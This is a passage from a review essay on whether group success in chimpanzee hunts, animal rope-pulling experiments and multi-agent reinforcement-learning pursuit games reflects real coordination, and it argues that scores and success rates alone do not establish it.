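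If the hunters' roles fit together well enough to increase the catch, groups should succeed more often than the same number of chimpanzees hunting independently. *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees* (Samuni, Preis and colleagues, 2018) covers 143 hunts by two Taï groups between 2013 and 2015. Lone hunters succeeded 16% of the time and group hunts 61%. Taking the lone hunts out of the reported average leaves about 3.4 hunters per group hunt, and 3.4 independent hunters with a 16% chance each would succeed about 45% of the time, less often than the groups did. However, there were only about 20 lone hunts, so the 16% is about three catches. If lone hunters had made five, the expected rate for independent hunters would be about 63% and the groups' advantage would disappear. Chimpanzees may also be more willing to join a hunt that is going well, in which case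 part of the link between group size and success would come from good hunts attracting more hunters.

Boesch's 2005 reply to a critic gives success rates of 63% to 89% for large groups in which all four roles appear. But large groups would do better than small ones even without these roles, so it would be better to compare hunts that have the same number of hunters, with and without an ambusher.

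The most important claim is that each hunter acts because of what the others are doing, and the evidence for it is thin. Boesch recorded how far ahead the hunters seemed to look. In a half anticipation, a hunter waits at the foot of a tree until the monkeys reach it and then rushes up. In a full anticipation, he is already in the tree when they arrive, so he must have judged their speed as well as their direction. Both are predictions about monkeys, and would be just as useful to a chimpanzee hunting alone. A double anticipation is the only kind in which a hunter acts on the effect that another chimpanzee's next move will have on the monkeys. Boesch saw eight of these, five of them by one male, Brutus. The table of meat shares in the same article lists 17, and the difference is not explained. Either count is about 1% of the recorded movements, or less.

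Boesch thinks the true number was higher, because observers could seldom see enough to tell. That's plausible, but the poor view also makes the eight cases harder to trust. To count a case, the observer has to know where the monkeys were heading, what the other hunter was about to do, and that the ambusher was relying on it. An old male who had only learned that fleeing monkeys tend to end up in a certain tree would go there too.

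Out of 262 anticipations, Boesch counted only four mistakes, in which a hunter chose a tree that no monkey could or did come to. The count may be low partly because observers are less likely to recognize a chimpanzee as an ambusher when no monkey enters its tree. Even taken at face value, it shows that the hunters were good at predicting where colobus monkeys would go.

The roles males take also vary with age. Males around ten years old mostly drive. Driving made up 70% of Marius's contributions to hunts and 60% of Ali's. Older males ambushed and blocked three to four times as often as young ones, and only males over 30 routinely made full anticipations. So a party with a ten-year-old and a forty-year-old will tend to have a driver and an ambusher even if neither pays attention to the other. Age doesn't fully determine a male's role, because all the males used all the roles. But showing that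 a male picks his role to suit his partners would require comparing what he does with different partners when the monkeys are in much the same position.

### The best move for each hunter

*Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello et al., 2005) offers a simpler explanation for the whole pattern. Each chimpanzee looks at the state of the chase from moment to moment and "decides what is best for it to do". If one male is already climbing behind the monkeys, a second who follows him will reach them late, if at all, so his best chance is to get in front of them. A third finds both places taken and does best at the side. The three now look like a driver, an ambusher and a blocker, although each only wanted to catch a monkey.

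This explanation rules out a joint plan or a shared goal, but not coordination, since the second male in the example went in front because the first was already behind. On a stricter version, he would have looked only at the monkeys, which were running away from the first male and towards an empty tree. The hunters would then not be adjusting to each other at all, and their actions would only have a common cause, which is the possibility Albiach-Serrano emphasizes.

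Boesch's reply is about motives. Drivers make only 1% of the captures and ambushers 11%, while chimpanzees following the hunt from the ground make 81%. Boesch argues that if every chimpanzee acted only for himself, they would all wait on the ground or set ambushes instead of driving, and group hunts would become rare. Yet Taï chimpanzees hunt about 250 times a year. Boesch compares them to a soccer team, which needs its defenders even though they seldom score.

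The meat data seem to support this. Boesch timed how long each chimpanzee ate after a successful hunt:

| Role in the hunt | Average minutes spent eating |
|---|---|
| Made the capture | 59 |
| Ambusher, double anticipation | 54 |
| Ambusher, full anticipation | 45 |
| Ambusher, half anticipation | 27 |
| Driver or chaser | 24 |
| Bystander | 28 |

Drivers and chasers ate for slightly less time than the chimpanzees who just watched. They seem to have gained nothing by helping with the hunt, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

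But a bystander gets his 28 minutes only if somebody else hunts. If there is a one in five chance that nobody else will start, waiting yields an average of 0.8 × 28, or about 22 minutes, while driving yields 24. Leaving aside the effort and the risk, a selfish chimpanzee should drive. Packer and Ruttan make a similar argument about lions, that what matters is how much an animal's own help changes the outcome. The calculation doesn't work for a male who takes over the driving when the hunt is already going, and Boesch says that males take turns at it. Boesch also counted any driver or chaser who caught a monkey as a captor, so the 24 minutes is the average for those who didn't catch one. It leaves out the successful catches, which matter especially for a chaser because he is trying to make one.

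Boesch's and Tomasello's explanations predict role switching equally well, so it doesn't favor either one. It shows that the males aren't following fixed habits, and Boesch also takes it to show that they can see the hunt from a partner's position. But if each male is an opportunist who reassesses the chase at every moment, as in Tomasello's explanation, he will also switch roles constantly, because his best move keeps changing.

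Some of the case against chimpanzee teamwork is out of date. In 2005 Tomasello and colleagues could write that no published experiment had shown chimpanzees collaborating by playing different, complementary roles. A later review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, describes such an experiment. One chimpanzee could see where the tools were, the other had the boxes of food, and the pairs quickly found a way to communicate. This shows that chimpanzees can take complementary roles in captivity, but it doesn't establish whether the Taï males do so when they hunt in the trees.

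### Meat for those who hunt

Boesch also concludes from the meat shares that the group rewards useful work, so that individuals don't gain by shirking. Ambushers might instead eat more because they happen to be close to the kill. In captive groups of three, John, Duguid and colleagues (2019), in *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*, found that closeness to the food when another chimpanzee got hold of it was the main predictor of a bystander's share, and that having helped made no difference. Boesch answers that at Taï the captor calls, everyone nearby gathers round screaming, and hardly anyone eats until they have calmed down.

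Samuni and colleagues tested this more carefully. In 53 successful hunts, they could identify both the hunters and everyone who begged for meat. Excluding captors, 97% of hunters who begged got a share, compared with 70% of bystanders. Hunters did not beg more persistently. Their begging bouts averaged 77 seconds, against 121 for bystanders, a difference that was not significant, and they harassed the owner of the meat no more often. They were not reliably closer to the meat either. Hunters are often up in separate trees when the monkey dies, while bystanders follow on the ground and often arrive sooner.

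This is good evidence that chimpanzees gain more by hunting than by watching. Samuni and colleagues conclude that hunting at Taï is a cooperative act in the sense of benefit, because joint participation raises success and hunters gain more than bystanders. They did not record roles or test whether the hunters coordinated their movements. If anything, the reward makes the self-interested explanation more plausible, since a male who gets meat for taking part has a reason to climb and chase his own monkey even if he ignores the other hunters.

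Samuni and colleagues also looked at hunt patrols, which came before 54% of the hunts. On a patrol, the chimpanzees travel close together, slowly and almost silently, stop often to scan the canopy, and walk past fruit trees without eating. Patrols lasted a little over an hour on average before the first hunting attempt. The chimpanzees made a kill on about 85% of days with a patrol and 47% of days without one. This is partly because they were more persistent after a failed first hunt, trying again on 86% of patrol days and only 10% of other days. Walking together like this for an hour does require the animals to adjust to each other, but that is evidence only about the patrol. Their hunting success could simply reflect that they all badly wanted meat that day. Samuni and colleagues say they cannot tell whether patrols build up the motivation to hunt or motivated chimpanzees go on patrol.

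### Impact hunters

At Kanyawara, researchers followed 11 adult males for more than a decade, as Harvard Gazette's *Chimpanzees have top guns on hunts* (2008) reports. In *Economic Profitability of Social Predation Among Wild Chimpanzees*, Gilby, Eberly and Wrangham (2008) found that adding up the males' individual hunting rates did not explain why larger parties, which have more males who might decide to hunt, were more likely to hunt. Two males hunted at persistently high rates, and hunts rarely happened when both were absent. The researchers called these two "impact males" and found no evidence of collaboration.

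According to *When cooperation begets cooperation* (McAuliffe, Wrangham and colleagues, 2015), the chance of a hunt rises from under 5% with two males in the party to about 40% with ten. As a rough comparison, if ten males acted as five independent pairs, each with a 5% chance of starting a hunt, the chance that at least one pair did so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The observed 40% is higher, so the males' decisions to hunt do seem to depend on each other. However, hunting is also more likely when plant food is plentiful, and if parties are larger at those times, some of the rise may be due to the food.

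Gilby, Machanda and colleagues (2015), in *Impact hunters catalyse cooperative hunting in two wild chimpanzee communities*, extended the work to 70 years of data from three communities. They identified five impact hunters in two of them, Kanyawara and Kasekela (a Gombe community). These males took part in hunts unusually often for their age and hunted first more often than chance would predict. A group hunt was also more likely when they were present at an encounter with colobus monkeys. Hunting declined in Kasekela after the impact hunter FG died, and in Kanyawara after the impact hunter MS stopped hunting often. The third community, Mitumba, had no impact hunters, and hunts there were more likely when more females were present.

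This is a removal test in the wild, and the group does worse when the partner is gone. ASU News' *Chaos or collaboration?* (2015), a university announcement of the study, sums up the view of Gilby and his colleagues as "every chimpanzee for himself", which is nearly the opposite of a team losing its leader.

For example, suppose the chance of getting meat is worth 3 to every male. The danger of going up first outweighs it at 5, because the adult male colobus attack whoever arrives, but the danger of going up after someone else is only 2, because the monkeys are already busy. An ordinary male will therefore join a hunt but not start one. If one bold male rates the danger of going first at just 2, he starts every hunt and the others follow. Without him, the hunting stops. Each male weighs only his own risks and gains, and once they are up in the trees, each may chase a different monkey and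 ignore the other males. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, in which one animal's selfish act happens to make things easier for others.

In this example the followers climb because the first male has climbed, so the slogan goes too far if it means that the males ignore each other altogether. Their climbing is contingent responding, at the level Albiach-Serrano calls action-dependent. It is evidence about how they decide whether to hunt, but not about whether they adjust their positions or roles during the hunt.

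### Reading the loss of a hunter

The declines at Kasekela and Kanyawara are only two cases, and they could have causes other than catalysis. When a community loses its keenest hunter, it loses the hunts he would have made himself, even if he had no effect on anyone else. Researchers also identify impact hunters from periods when hunting was frequent, and hunting is likely to fall somewhat after an unusually busy period anyway.

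FG's death removed his hunting, his company and his place in the hierarchy all at once, whereas MS was still alive and only hunted less. The change in MS is closer to partner replacement, and it suggests that his hunting made the difference. But if MS hunted less because the monkeys had become scarcer or harder to catch, the others would have hunted less for the same reason. FG's death is less open to this objection.

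McAuliffe and colleagues point out a missing control in some similar work on ants. In certain colonies a small minority of workers does most of the work of moving the nest, and the move took much longer when researchers removed those workers. Removing any group of workers might have slowed the move, so the experiment needs a comparison in which researchers remove the same proportion of ordinary workers. For chimpanzees, the comparison would be how hunting changed after an ordinary male died, and seventy years of records should contain plenty of such deaths. If hunting fell just as much after those deaths, impact hunters would not be special.

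Even a perfect control would show only that the impact hunter mattered. Testing whether the others coordinated with him would require tracking both the chimpanzees and the monkeys after the others climbed. If he only catalyzed the hunt, he would affect whether others joined, but his position should not help predict a follower's later movements once the monkeys' positions are known. If they were coordinating, a follower would shift when the impact hunter changed direction, even before the monkeys reacted. Success rates would not be enough, because an impact hunter who draws the colobus males' attacks leaves the others freer to make a catch. His absence would therefore lower their success even if none of them had ever adjusted to him.

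None of this contradicts the reports from Taï, because the forests differ. Boesch expects coordination to matter most where an unbroken high canopy lets the monkeys escape in every direction. One test at Taï would be to compare hunts with and without Brutus, with comparable monkeys and numbers of hunters. If the other males ambushed less, or in different places, when he was elsewhere, that would be better evidence of coordination than a fall in the number of hunts.

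### Hunting barks

Chimpanzees sometimes bark before a hunt, and the bark sounds different from the ones they give in other situations. In *Vocal signals facilitate cooperative hunting in wild chimpanzees*, Mine, Slocombe and colleagues (2022) analyzed 232 hunting events from 23 years of records at Kanyawara, all events in which they knew which chimpanzees, if any, had barked. At least one chimpanzee barked in 39% of them, nearly always before the hunt began, by an average of 47 seconds. A chimpanzee who barked was far more likely to hunt than one who didn't. After barks, a larger share of the party joined in, the hunt started sooner, and the first kill came faster. The chance of making a kill at all did not clearly change.

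ASU News' *Communication by chimpanzees improves cooperative hunting success* (2022) says that chimpanzees catalyze group hunts by barking. The paper itself, which Gilby co-authored, reports only correlations. It leaves open whether listeners use the barks to judge how many others will hunt or just get excited by the noise. The barks might also startle the monkeys into the open.

Good hunting conditions are another possible explanation. A troop with many infants in a broken canopy might both excite the chimpanzees into barking and be easier to catch. Mine and colleagues think this unlikely, because good conditions should have made kills more probable, and barks did not predict a higher chance of a kill. But their estimate is too imprecise to exclude a sizable effect of conditions. It is compatible with anything from a 30% reduction in the odds of a kill when chimpanzees bark to an increase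 of almost two and a half times. Faster kills are also what one would expect if the prey were easier to catch.

In the same data, more of the party joined in when an impact hunter was there, as expected, but the first kill took longer. The delay fits poorly with the idea that impact hunters make hunting easier for everyone. Mine and colleagues suggest that impact hunters may keep going in difficult hunts that others would abandon.

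They also propose an experiment that would keep the prey constant. In a place with no monkeys, researchers would play the same recorded monkey calls with either hunting barks or chimpanzee calls from some other context, so any difference in how the listeners behaved would have to come from the chimpanzee calls. If they searched the canopy for longer after hunting barks, the barks would be a real catalyst. One could also play the barks from different sides of the recorded monkeys. Chimpanzees who were merely excited might head straight for the monkeys wherever the barks came from, while those who were coordinating might move to the side that the barking hunter had left open.

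## Rope-pulling tests with a delayed or missing partner

Captive experiments avoid the problem of moving prey by putting food on a tray that stays still until somebody pulls it. The experimenter also decides when the partner arrives and whether the task needs a partner.

The most widely used version is the loose-string test. A rope runs through loops on the tray, and its ends reach into the enclosure too far apart for one animal to hold both. If two animals pull together, the tray slides towards them. If one pulls alone, the rope comes out of the loops and neither animal can get the food. Suchak et al. (2014) explain in *Ape duos and trios* that tests with heavy trays or levers lack this penalty. In those tests, an animal that starts too early can try again.

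### Pulling at the same moment by chance

Chalmeau, Visalberghi and Gallo (1997), in *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella fail to understand a cooperative task*, gave two groups of monkeys a pair of handles that released food when pulled at the same time. The handles were too far apart for one monkey to pull both. Boesch attributes these monkeys' successes to coincidence.

Coincidences like this can be common. Suppose two monkeys each pull six times a minute at random moments, and each pull lasts two seconds. Two pulls overlap if they start less than two seconds apart, so the expected number of overlaps per minute is

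6 × 6 × 4/60 = 2.4.

If each monkey pulls three times a minute, the number of joint successes is only 0.6. So if both monkeys merely learn that pulling brings a reward and pull twice as often, their joint successes quadruple. An observer could easily mistake this for learning to cooperate.

Frequent pulling doesn't help with a loose string, because one early pull ends the trial. But two animals let in together may reach the string together and pull as soon as they get there. Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Keas Perform Similarly to Chimpanzees and Elephants when Solving Collaborative Tasks*, tested four keas (New Zealand parrots) in two fixed pairs. One pair succeeded in 18 of its first 20 trials, and the other reached 20 out of 20 in its third session. Heaney and colleagues accept that the birds may have pulled together simply because they entered together, in which case the opening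 of the doors would have caused both pulls.

### A partner who arrives late

Delaying the partner rules out both of these explanations, because an animal that pulls constantly, or as soon as it reaches the rope, will lose the food before its partner arrives.

Heaney and colleagues first trained the keas with delays of one or two seconds, then increased the delay in steps to 25 seconds. Each bird made between 13 and 49 errors during training. In the test, the delays varied unpredictably up to 65 seconds, and each bird succeeded in 75% to 92% of its trials. The keas did about as well on delays longer than any in training as they did on shorter ones.

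Heaney and colleagues compare this with earlier results for dogs, chimpanzees and elephants. In *Wolves and dogs recruit human partners in the cooperative string-pulling task*, Range, Kassis and colleagues (2019) tested wolves and a second group of dogs, both working with familiar human trainers.

| Animals | Longest successful wait |
|---|---|
| Pet dogs with another dog | 2 seconds |
| Wolves and dogs with a human | 10 seconds |
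| Chimpanzees | 30 seconds |
| Elephants | 45 seconds |
| Keas | 65 seconds |

Except for the pet dogs, who failed at 15 seconds, these are the longest delays the experimenters tried, so the delays don't rank the species by how well they understand cooperation. Waiting also takes self-control, which may have been easier for the keas because their partners often shook the door while trying to get in, and this could have distracted the keas from the rope.

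A bigger problem with the delay test is that an animal can pass it by following the rule "pull when another animal is near". Trial and error could teach this rule, because in training, pulling brings food when the partner is there and loses it when the partner is away. The animal would not need to know that its partner pulls anything. The rule works for a delay of any length, so success at 65 seconds after practice at 25 seconds is no evidence against it. Baruah, Call and Seed (2026), in *Cooperation in brown capuchin monkeys*, make the related criticism that gradually lengthening the delay may itself train animals to wait.

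One way to test whether an animal is responding to its partner's actions or only to its presence is to have a partner who is there but does nothing. Wallner Werneck Mendes, Cimarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Pet dogs prefer to work alone*, describe an earlier experiment in which keas pulled when a human partner was present but not pulling, so these birds were responding only to presence. In a follow-up, keas trained to attend to what the human did with the string cooperated more successfully. But when the rope was short, which required closer timing, they still failed if the partner came late.

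### A partner who is absent or out of sight

With a heavy tray, pulling early wastes only effort, so researchers can't rely on whether an animal waits. They can instead compare how fast it pulls with and without a partner. Mendres and de Waal (2000) did this in *Capuchins do cooperate*, with capuchins in adjoining compartments. Two monkeys had to pull together to bring the tray in, but only one got the apple, which it could share through the mesh. When the helper was free to come and go, the other monkey pulled faster while the helper was there.

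Chalmeau and colleagues had reported the opposite, that the number of pulls did not depend on whether another monkey was close. Mendres and de Waal object that this finding compared counts, not rates. Suppose a partner is near for ten minutes of an hour, and a monkey pulls 20 times in those ten minutes and 20 times in the other 50. The counts are equal, but the monkey pulls five times as fast when the partner is near.

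Monkeys that pull faster in company could be following the rule about a nearby partner, or company could simply make them more excited. The stronger evidence comes from trials in which Mendres and de Waal put an opaque panel between the two monkeys. The monkeys pulled as often as before but succeeded less. If they had been ignoring each other, their pulls should have coincided about as often with the panel in place, so they were probably using the sight of their partner to time their pulls.

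This result does not hold for every task. Mendres and de Waal mention an experiment in their laboratory in which capuchins had to press levers together for juice. Only one pair learned the task, and blocking their view made no difference. In *Solving a cooperation task without taking into account the partner's behavior*, all four pairs of capuchins succeeded at pulling two handles, but the partner's behavior had no effect on their pulling, and its position had only some effect. Mendres and de Waal suggest that the heavy tray is easier to learn because a monkey can feel when its partner lets go. If so, whether capuchins respond to a partner's actions depends on how well the apparatus lets them notice those actions.

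### A task that one animal can do alone

A kea following the rule "pull when another animal is near" would wait for a partner every time, even when it could get the food alone at once. To test for this, Heaney and colleagues gave each kea two kinds of tray in mixed order. One needed two birds, and the other had both ends of the rope within the kea's own reach. The partner came late in both cases.

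One kea made the right choice in all 20 trials, two in 15 each, and one in 14, so these keas were doing more than waiting for company. The kea with 14 was right in only five of its first ten trials but nine of its last ten.

The birds may instead have learned a habit for each tray, such as pulling when there were two ends and waiting when there was one. They had practised with both trays for 10 to 40 trials. Heaney and colleagues point out that the birds with more practice did worse in the test, which we would not expect if practice had taught them the answer. But each bird practised until it passed, so the slowest learners got the most practice, and slow learners would probably also do worse in the test. The bird that made no errors in practice or in the test is better evidence against gradual learning.

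In another experiment, each kea chose between two trays that both needed a partner. On one tray, the partner's end of the rope lay coiled out of reach. The keas picked the workable tray 9, 9, 10 and 14 times out of 20, which is not reliably better than guessing. They seemed to know when they needed a partner but not that the partner had to be able to reach the rope. Heaney and colleagues suggest that the birds may instead have known the partner had to pull but couldn't judge whether its rope was within reach. Elephants did better on this test, though they may have relied on seeing a partner and feeling tension on the rope.

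### Fetching a partner and choosing between two

In the delay test, the partner arrives regardless of what the animal does. Range and colleagues argue that fetching a partner is harder, because the animal has to decide to do it before the partner is there and then walk away from food it can see. A rule about what to do when a partner is near doesn't help with that decision.

Heaney and colleagues cite Melis and colleagues (2006) as the first to show such flexibility with a loose string. Eight chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda could remove a wooden peg to let a partner in from the next room. The rope ends were three meters apart in trials where a chimpanzee needed help, and 55 centimeters apart in trials where it could pull both by itself. In the second session, the chimpanzees opened the door in 97% of the trials that needed a partner and 30% of those that didn't. Much of the 30% came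 from two animals that opened it in most trials of both kinds.

This rules out curiosity or a liking for company as the reason chimpanzees open doors, since both would apply equally when the rope ends were close together. It doesn't show that they valued working together. Bullinger (2011) notes that it makes sense for an animal to fetch help only when necessary, since it would otherwise have to share the food.

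Melis and colleagues then let six of the chimpanzees choose between two partners, one of whom had been much better at the task. On the first day they showed no preference. On a later day they chose the better partner in 30 of the 34 trials in which they fetched anyone. They distinguished between the partners, but they may not have noticed what made one better. In about three-quarters of their choices, they kept a partner after a success or switched after a failure. That strategy requires an animal to remember which partner goes with food, but not to see that one of them pulls too early.

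Range and colleagues adapted the door test for wolves and dogs, who could let in a human partner by stepping on a marker beside the human's compartment. The animals succeeded in 72.5% of the trials they could do alone and 56% of those that needed a partner. An animal that always pulled would have scored 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second. However, the experimenter called both the animal and the human and held up two treats when the task needed a partner, and otherwise called only the animal and held up one. An animal could have learned to use this signal without understanding how the ropes worked.

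### Pigs that opened the door anyway

McGetrick, Brosche and colleagues (2025), in *Pigs solve a cooperative task without showing a clear understanding*, tested young pigs on a box with food behind a log. Two pigs normally had to lift the log together with their snouts, and each tested pig had done this between 17 and 424 times. Other pigs had already failed a delay test with this kind of box, but they had little reason to wait, because lifting too early does not disable it. McGetrick and colleagues therefore gave each pig a door it could open to let in a familiar partner.

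They tested 29 pigs, from 15 pairs, in five conditions:

| What the pig found | Needs a partner? | Partner next door? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint log with food behind it | yes | yes |
| Joint log with food behind it | yes | no |
| Two short logs, each light enough for one pig | no | yes |
| Log already up, food available | no | yes |
| Log already up, no food | no | yes |

The pigs opened the door in more than 90% of sessions. They were about as quick when nobody was next door, or when there was no food and nothing to lift, as when they needed a partner and one was there. If they had understood the task, they should have been fastest in that last case.

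The pigs took longer to reach the door with the two short logs than with the joint log. The other conditions suggest that this was because a pig that tries a short log usually succeeds and stops to eat before going to the door. When McGetrick and colleagues measured the time from the pig's last moment at the box, the difference disappeared. If they had compared only the short-log and joint-log conditions, the results would have matched what one expects from pigs that fetch help when they need it.

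The pigs then had three days of extra practice in the test pen, and lifted the joint log with a partner sooner. Those that had lifted it most often in the original training now opened the door more quickly when they needed a partner, but not when they could lift a log alone. This might be the beginning of understanding, but the researchers only had time to repeat two of the five conditions, and the measurement from the last moment at the box still showed no difference.

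The results do not prove that pigs can't understand the need for a partner. The pigs tested were only a few weeks old and may not have known that opening the door would bring a partner in. The chimpanzees, wolves and dogs improved after extra training on that point.

### A human hand or a falling lever

Passing the door test requires an animal to know when it needs a partner, but not what the partner does. In *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?*, Warren, McEwen and Call (2025) used a form of partner replacement to test whether chimpanzees know what the partner does. Ten chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo learned to get a grape from a small see-saw. For five of them, the experimenter tipped the see-saw by hand. For the other five, a weighted lever fell on it while the experimenter looked away. Either way, the grape rolled within reach, and the chimpanzee pulled it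 in on a strip of paper. After 100 trials, the experimenter and the lever stopped tipping the see-saw, and the chimpanzees had 12 trials to tip it themselves.

Chimpanzees who had worked with a human should have found it easier to take over the partner's action if they had kept track of it as well as their own. Overall they did no better than the lever group, and three chimpanzees in each group got the grape at least once. But two of those who had worked with the human pressed the see-saw down by hand, as she had, six times each. None of the lever group did this, and they mostly tipped it with the strip of paper, perhaps by accident while trying to pull.

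Warren and colleagues found a highly significant difference in method when they compared successful trials, but all 12 hand presses came from two chimpanzees. If those two would have used their hands regardless of their training, the chance that both ended up in the human group is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. Warren and colleagues warn that individual differences could explain the result. The human's hand may also have drawn the chimpanzees' attention to the right spot on the see-saw without making them think of pressing it as a partner's job.

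### Dogs that could work alone

In the usual rope test, an animal gets food only by cooperating, so success doesn't show whether it would still cooperate if it could get food alone. Wallner Werneck Mendes and colleagues gave 23 pairs of pet dogs that choice in a test based on the stag hunt, a game in which two players can each take a small prize alone or get a larger one if both go for it. One side of a rotating platform held a table that slid forward only if one dog pulled a rope while the other pulled a drawer. On the other side, each dog could get food by itself. The joint table held better food for 11 pairs, while the other 12 pairs found the same food on both sides.

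Both dogs chose the joint table in only 5% of trials, and they mostly worked alone whatever the partner did and whichever food was on offer. Even that 5% may not reflect coordination, because if each dog independently chose the joint table in 22% of trials, both would choose it in about 5%.

We can't conclude that dogs are unable to cooperate, because the researchers kept training to a minimum and trained each dog on its own action separately. The joint table also took more effort, since both dogs had to keep pulling with similar force, and many may have given up before finding out that pulling together worked. Two animals can also fail because they don't get along. In Baruah and colleagues' study, capuchins free to choose their partners were more likely to cooperate with those they tolerated close to food. The dogs lived together, though, and their owners reported no aggression over food.

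Chimpanzees have done much better in stag hunts. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (Tomasello, 2022) describes one in which they had to abandon raisins to get bananas together. Usually one chimpanzee set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard for them to see each other, they succeeded less often, and they never called or gestured before leaving the raisins. The follower was responding to its partner's actions, even though the two had not agreed on a plan.

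### Varying need separately from presence

These experiments suggest a test that works for any agent, including a learned one. The table gives the predictions of four simple policies for a task like the loose string:

| Situation | Always pull | Pull if partner is near | Consider need and presence | Consider need and partner's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner needed and pulling | pull | pull | pull | pull |
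| Partner needed but absent | pull | wait | wait | wait |
| Partner needed, present but idle | pull | pull | pull | wait |
| Partner not needed and absent | pull | wait | pull | pull |

A delay test covers only the first two rows, so three of the four policies pass it. To test whether an agent knows when it needs a partner, the experimenter has to include a task it can do alone and leave the partner out. To test whether the agent responds to the partner's action, the experimenter needs a partner who is present but does nothing. An agent in the last column can't always wait for its partner to pull first, though, because two such agents would wait forever. It has to respond to signs that the partner is about to pull, such as taking hold of the rope.

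In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used several of these controls with mice. Two mice in neighboring compartments got water if they poked their noses into separate ports within 0.75 seconds of each other. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, the researchers matched one mouse's pokes with its partner's pokes from a different trial. This keeps each mouse's timing habits but removes any coordination between the two. After training, 76% of pairs did better than this baseline, and blocking their view of each other reduced their success.

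Jiang and colleagues also kept the partner present but varied whether it was needed. When each mouse got water for its own pokes, the pair's coordination was no better than chance, so the presence of another mouse was not enough to produce it. Coordination was also at chance when one mouse could get water alone and only the other needed a matching poke. Copying alone should have worked in that case, so the mice had probably succeeded earlier because both adjusted to each other.

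Artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning on a similar task also learned to wait when their partner was far away. This waiting does not by itself show which policy they learned, because "go when the partner is near" would also produce it. In software, experimenters can easily run every row of the table from exactly the same starting position, changing only the partner or whether one is needed.

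An agent's training makes its behavior in these tests hard to interpret. An agent trained only on tasks that need a partner may wait in a solo task simply because the situation is new. One trained on both kinds of task may have learned a separate habit for each, as the keas may have done with their two trays. A better test would train the agent on both and then change the cues that show whether it needs a partner, for example by moving the rope ends to distances it has never seen. An agent that had only memorized the training layouts would then be unlikely to wait at the right times.

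## Simulated predators that scored well without measurable coordination

In the pursuit game, the machine task closest to a lion hunt, several simulated predators chase a prey around a bounded arena. Researchers have usually judged cooperation in such games by the score. *Strategic Maneuver and Disruption with Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Asher, Basak and colleagues, 2022), a review led by the US Army Research Laboratory, criticizes the term "coordination" as typically ill-defined and often meaning only that a group did well at a cooperative task. Four years earlier, researchers at the same laboratory had tested whether high scores and coordination go together in a small experiment, and the best team showed hardly any measurable coordination.

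### Chasers, springs and trained predators

In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) put three identical predators and one prey in a flat arena. The prey's maximum acceleration was 33% higher than a predator's and its top speed was 25% higher, so it would be very hard for a lone predator to catch. Whenever any predator touched the prey, all three received the same fixed reward and the prey received a penalty.

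The study compared three kinds of predator. Chasers followed a hand-written rule to accelerate as hard as possible straight at the prey. They could not coordinate, because nothing in the rule referred to the other predators. Spring predators also went for the prey, but they were connected by simulated springs, so they inevitably affected one another. Each one's movement was the sum of its own pull towards the prey and the pull of the springs. The third kind learned using multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG).

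In MADDPG, each agent has two neural networks. The actor is its policy, and turns the agent's own observation into an action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and training nudges the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. For agent i in a group of n, with observations o and actions a, the two networks are

actor: aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

critic: Qᵢ(o₁, …, oₙ, a₁, …, aₙ).

The critic receives every agent's observations and actions, while the actor receives only its own agent's observation. This helps because the same lunge may succeed when a partner is blocking the way out and fail when the partner is elsewhere. If the critic's input covered only the lunge, the results would appear erratic. After training, only the actors are used. A predator's observation includes its teammates' positions, so the trained predators had the information they needed to coordinate, and their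 training method was designed to help them use it.

Barton and colleagues trained for 100,000 episodes and then recorded ten test episodes for each kind of predator:

| Predators | Mean reward | 95% interval | Influence of one predator on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | 1.38 to 2.32 | indistinguishable from zero |
| Springs | 4.29 | 3.63 to 4.95 | strong |
| MADDPG | 13.70 | 11.86 to 15.54 | barely above the chasers |

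The paper probably mislabels these rewards as "log scaled". It describes the trained predators as earning roughly ten times as much as the chasers, and the gap is about sevenfold if the rewards are ordinary numbers. If they were natural logarithms, the trained predators would have earned about 140,000 times as much.

### Scoring more without a team

The trained predators could have opened the sevenfold gap without teamwork. A chaser always heads for where the prey is now, which is a poor way to catch something faster. A predator that learned to head for where the prey is about to be would catch more without needing a partner.

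The three teams also faced different prey, because in every condition the prey learned by MADDPG against the predators it would meet in the test. The prey trained against chasers had 100,000 episodes to practise against one simple rule, whereas the prey in the MADDPG condition practised against predators that kept changing. The prey in the MADDPG condition may therefore have been worse at dodging, which would raise the MADDPG predators' score.

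The experiment has no baseline to show whether the predators' score required coordination. The score counts contacts with the prey, so the contacts of predators that ignore each other add up. If one trained predator could score 4.6 alone against the same prey, three would score about 13.7 without any coordination. Barton and colleagues didn't train lone predators, or predators that couldn't see each other, so we don't know whether 4.6 is realistic.

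Other work has inferred cooperation from score alone in much the same game. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) compared MADDPG with predators that each learned separately. MADDPG's predators earned slightly more, which the paper attributes to their having "learned to cooperate better". But predators that were only slightly better at interception would produce the same reward curve.

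### Convergent cross mapping

Barton and colleagues measured influence separately from the score using convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology. Sugihara, May and colleagues (2012) developed it in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* for systems such as fisheries, where researchers have long records but can't run experiments. The method tests whether one thing affects another by trying to reconstruct the cause from the record of the effect. For example, weather affects fish, so one can partly reconstruct the weather from a long record of fish numbers, but the weather record contains no traces of the fish.

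This can work if, for example, predator Y moves along a line and goes halfway towards its partner X at every step. If Y moves from 4 to 6, X must have been at 8, so two successive positions of Y are enough to recover where X was.

Convergent cross mapping does this without knowing Y's rule. To test whether X influences Y, it goes through these steps, which Yuan and Shou, in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, set out in detail:

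1. For each time t, put Y's current value together with some earlier ones, for example [Y(t), Y(t−τ), Y(t−2τ)], where τ is a fixed delay. This list stands in for the state of the whole system. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens says that in a deterministic system, enough lagged values of one variable will almost always identify that state.
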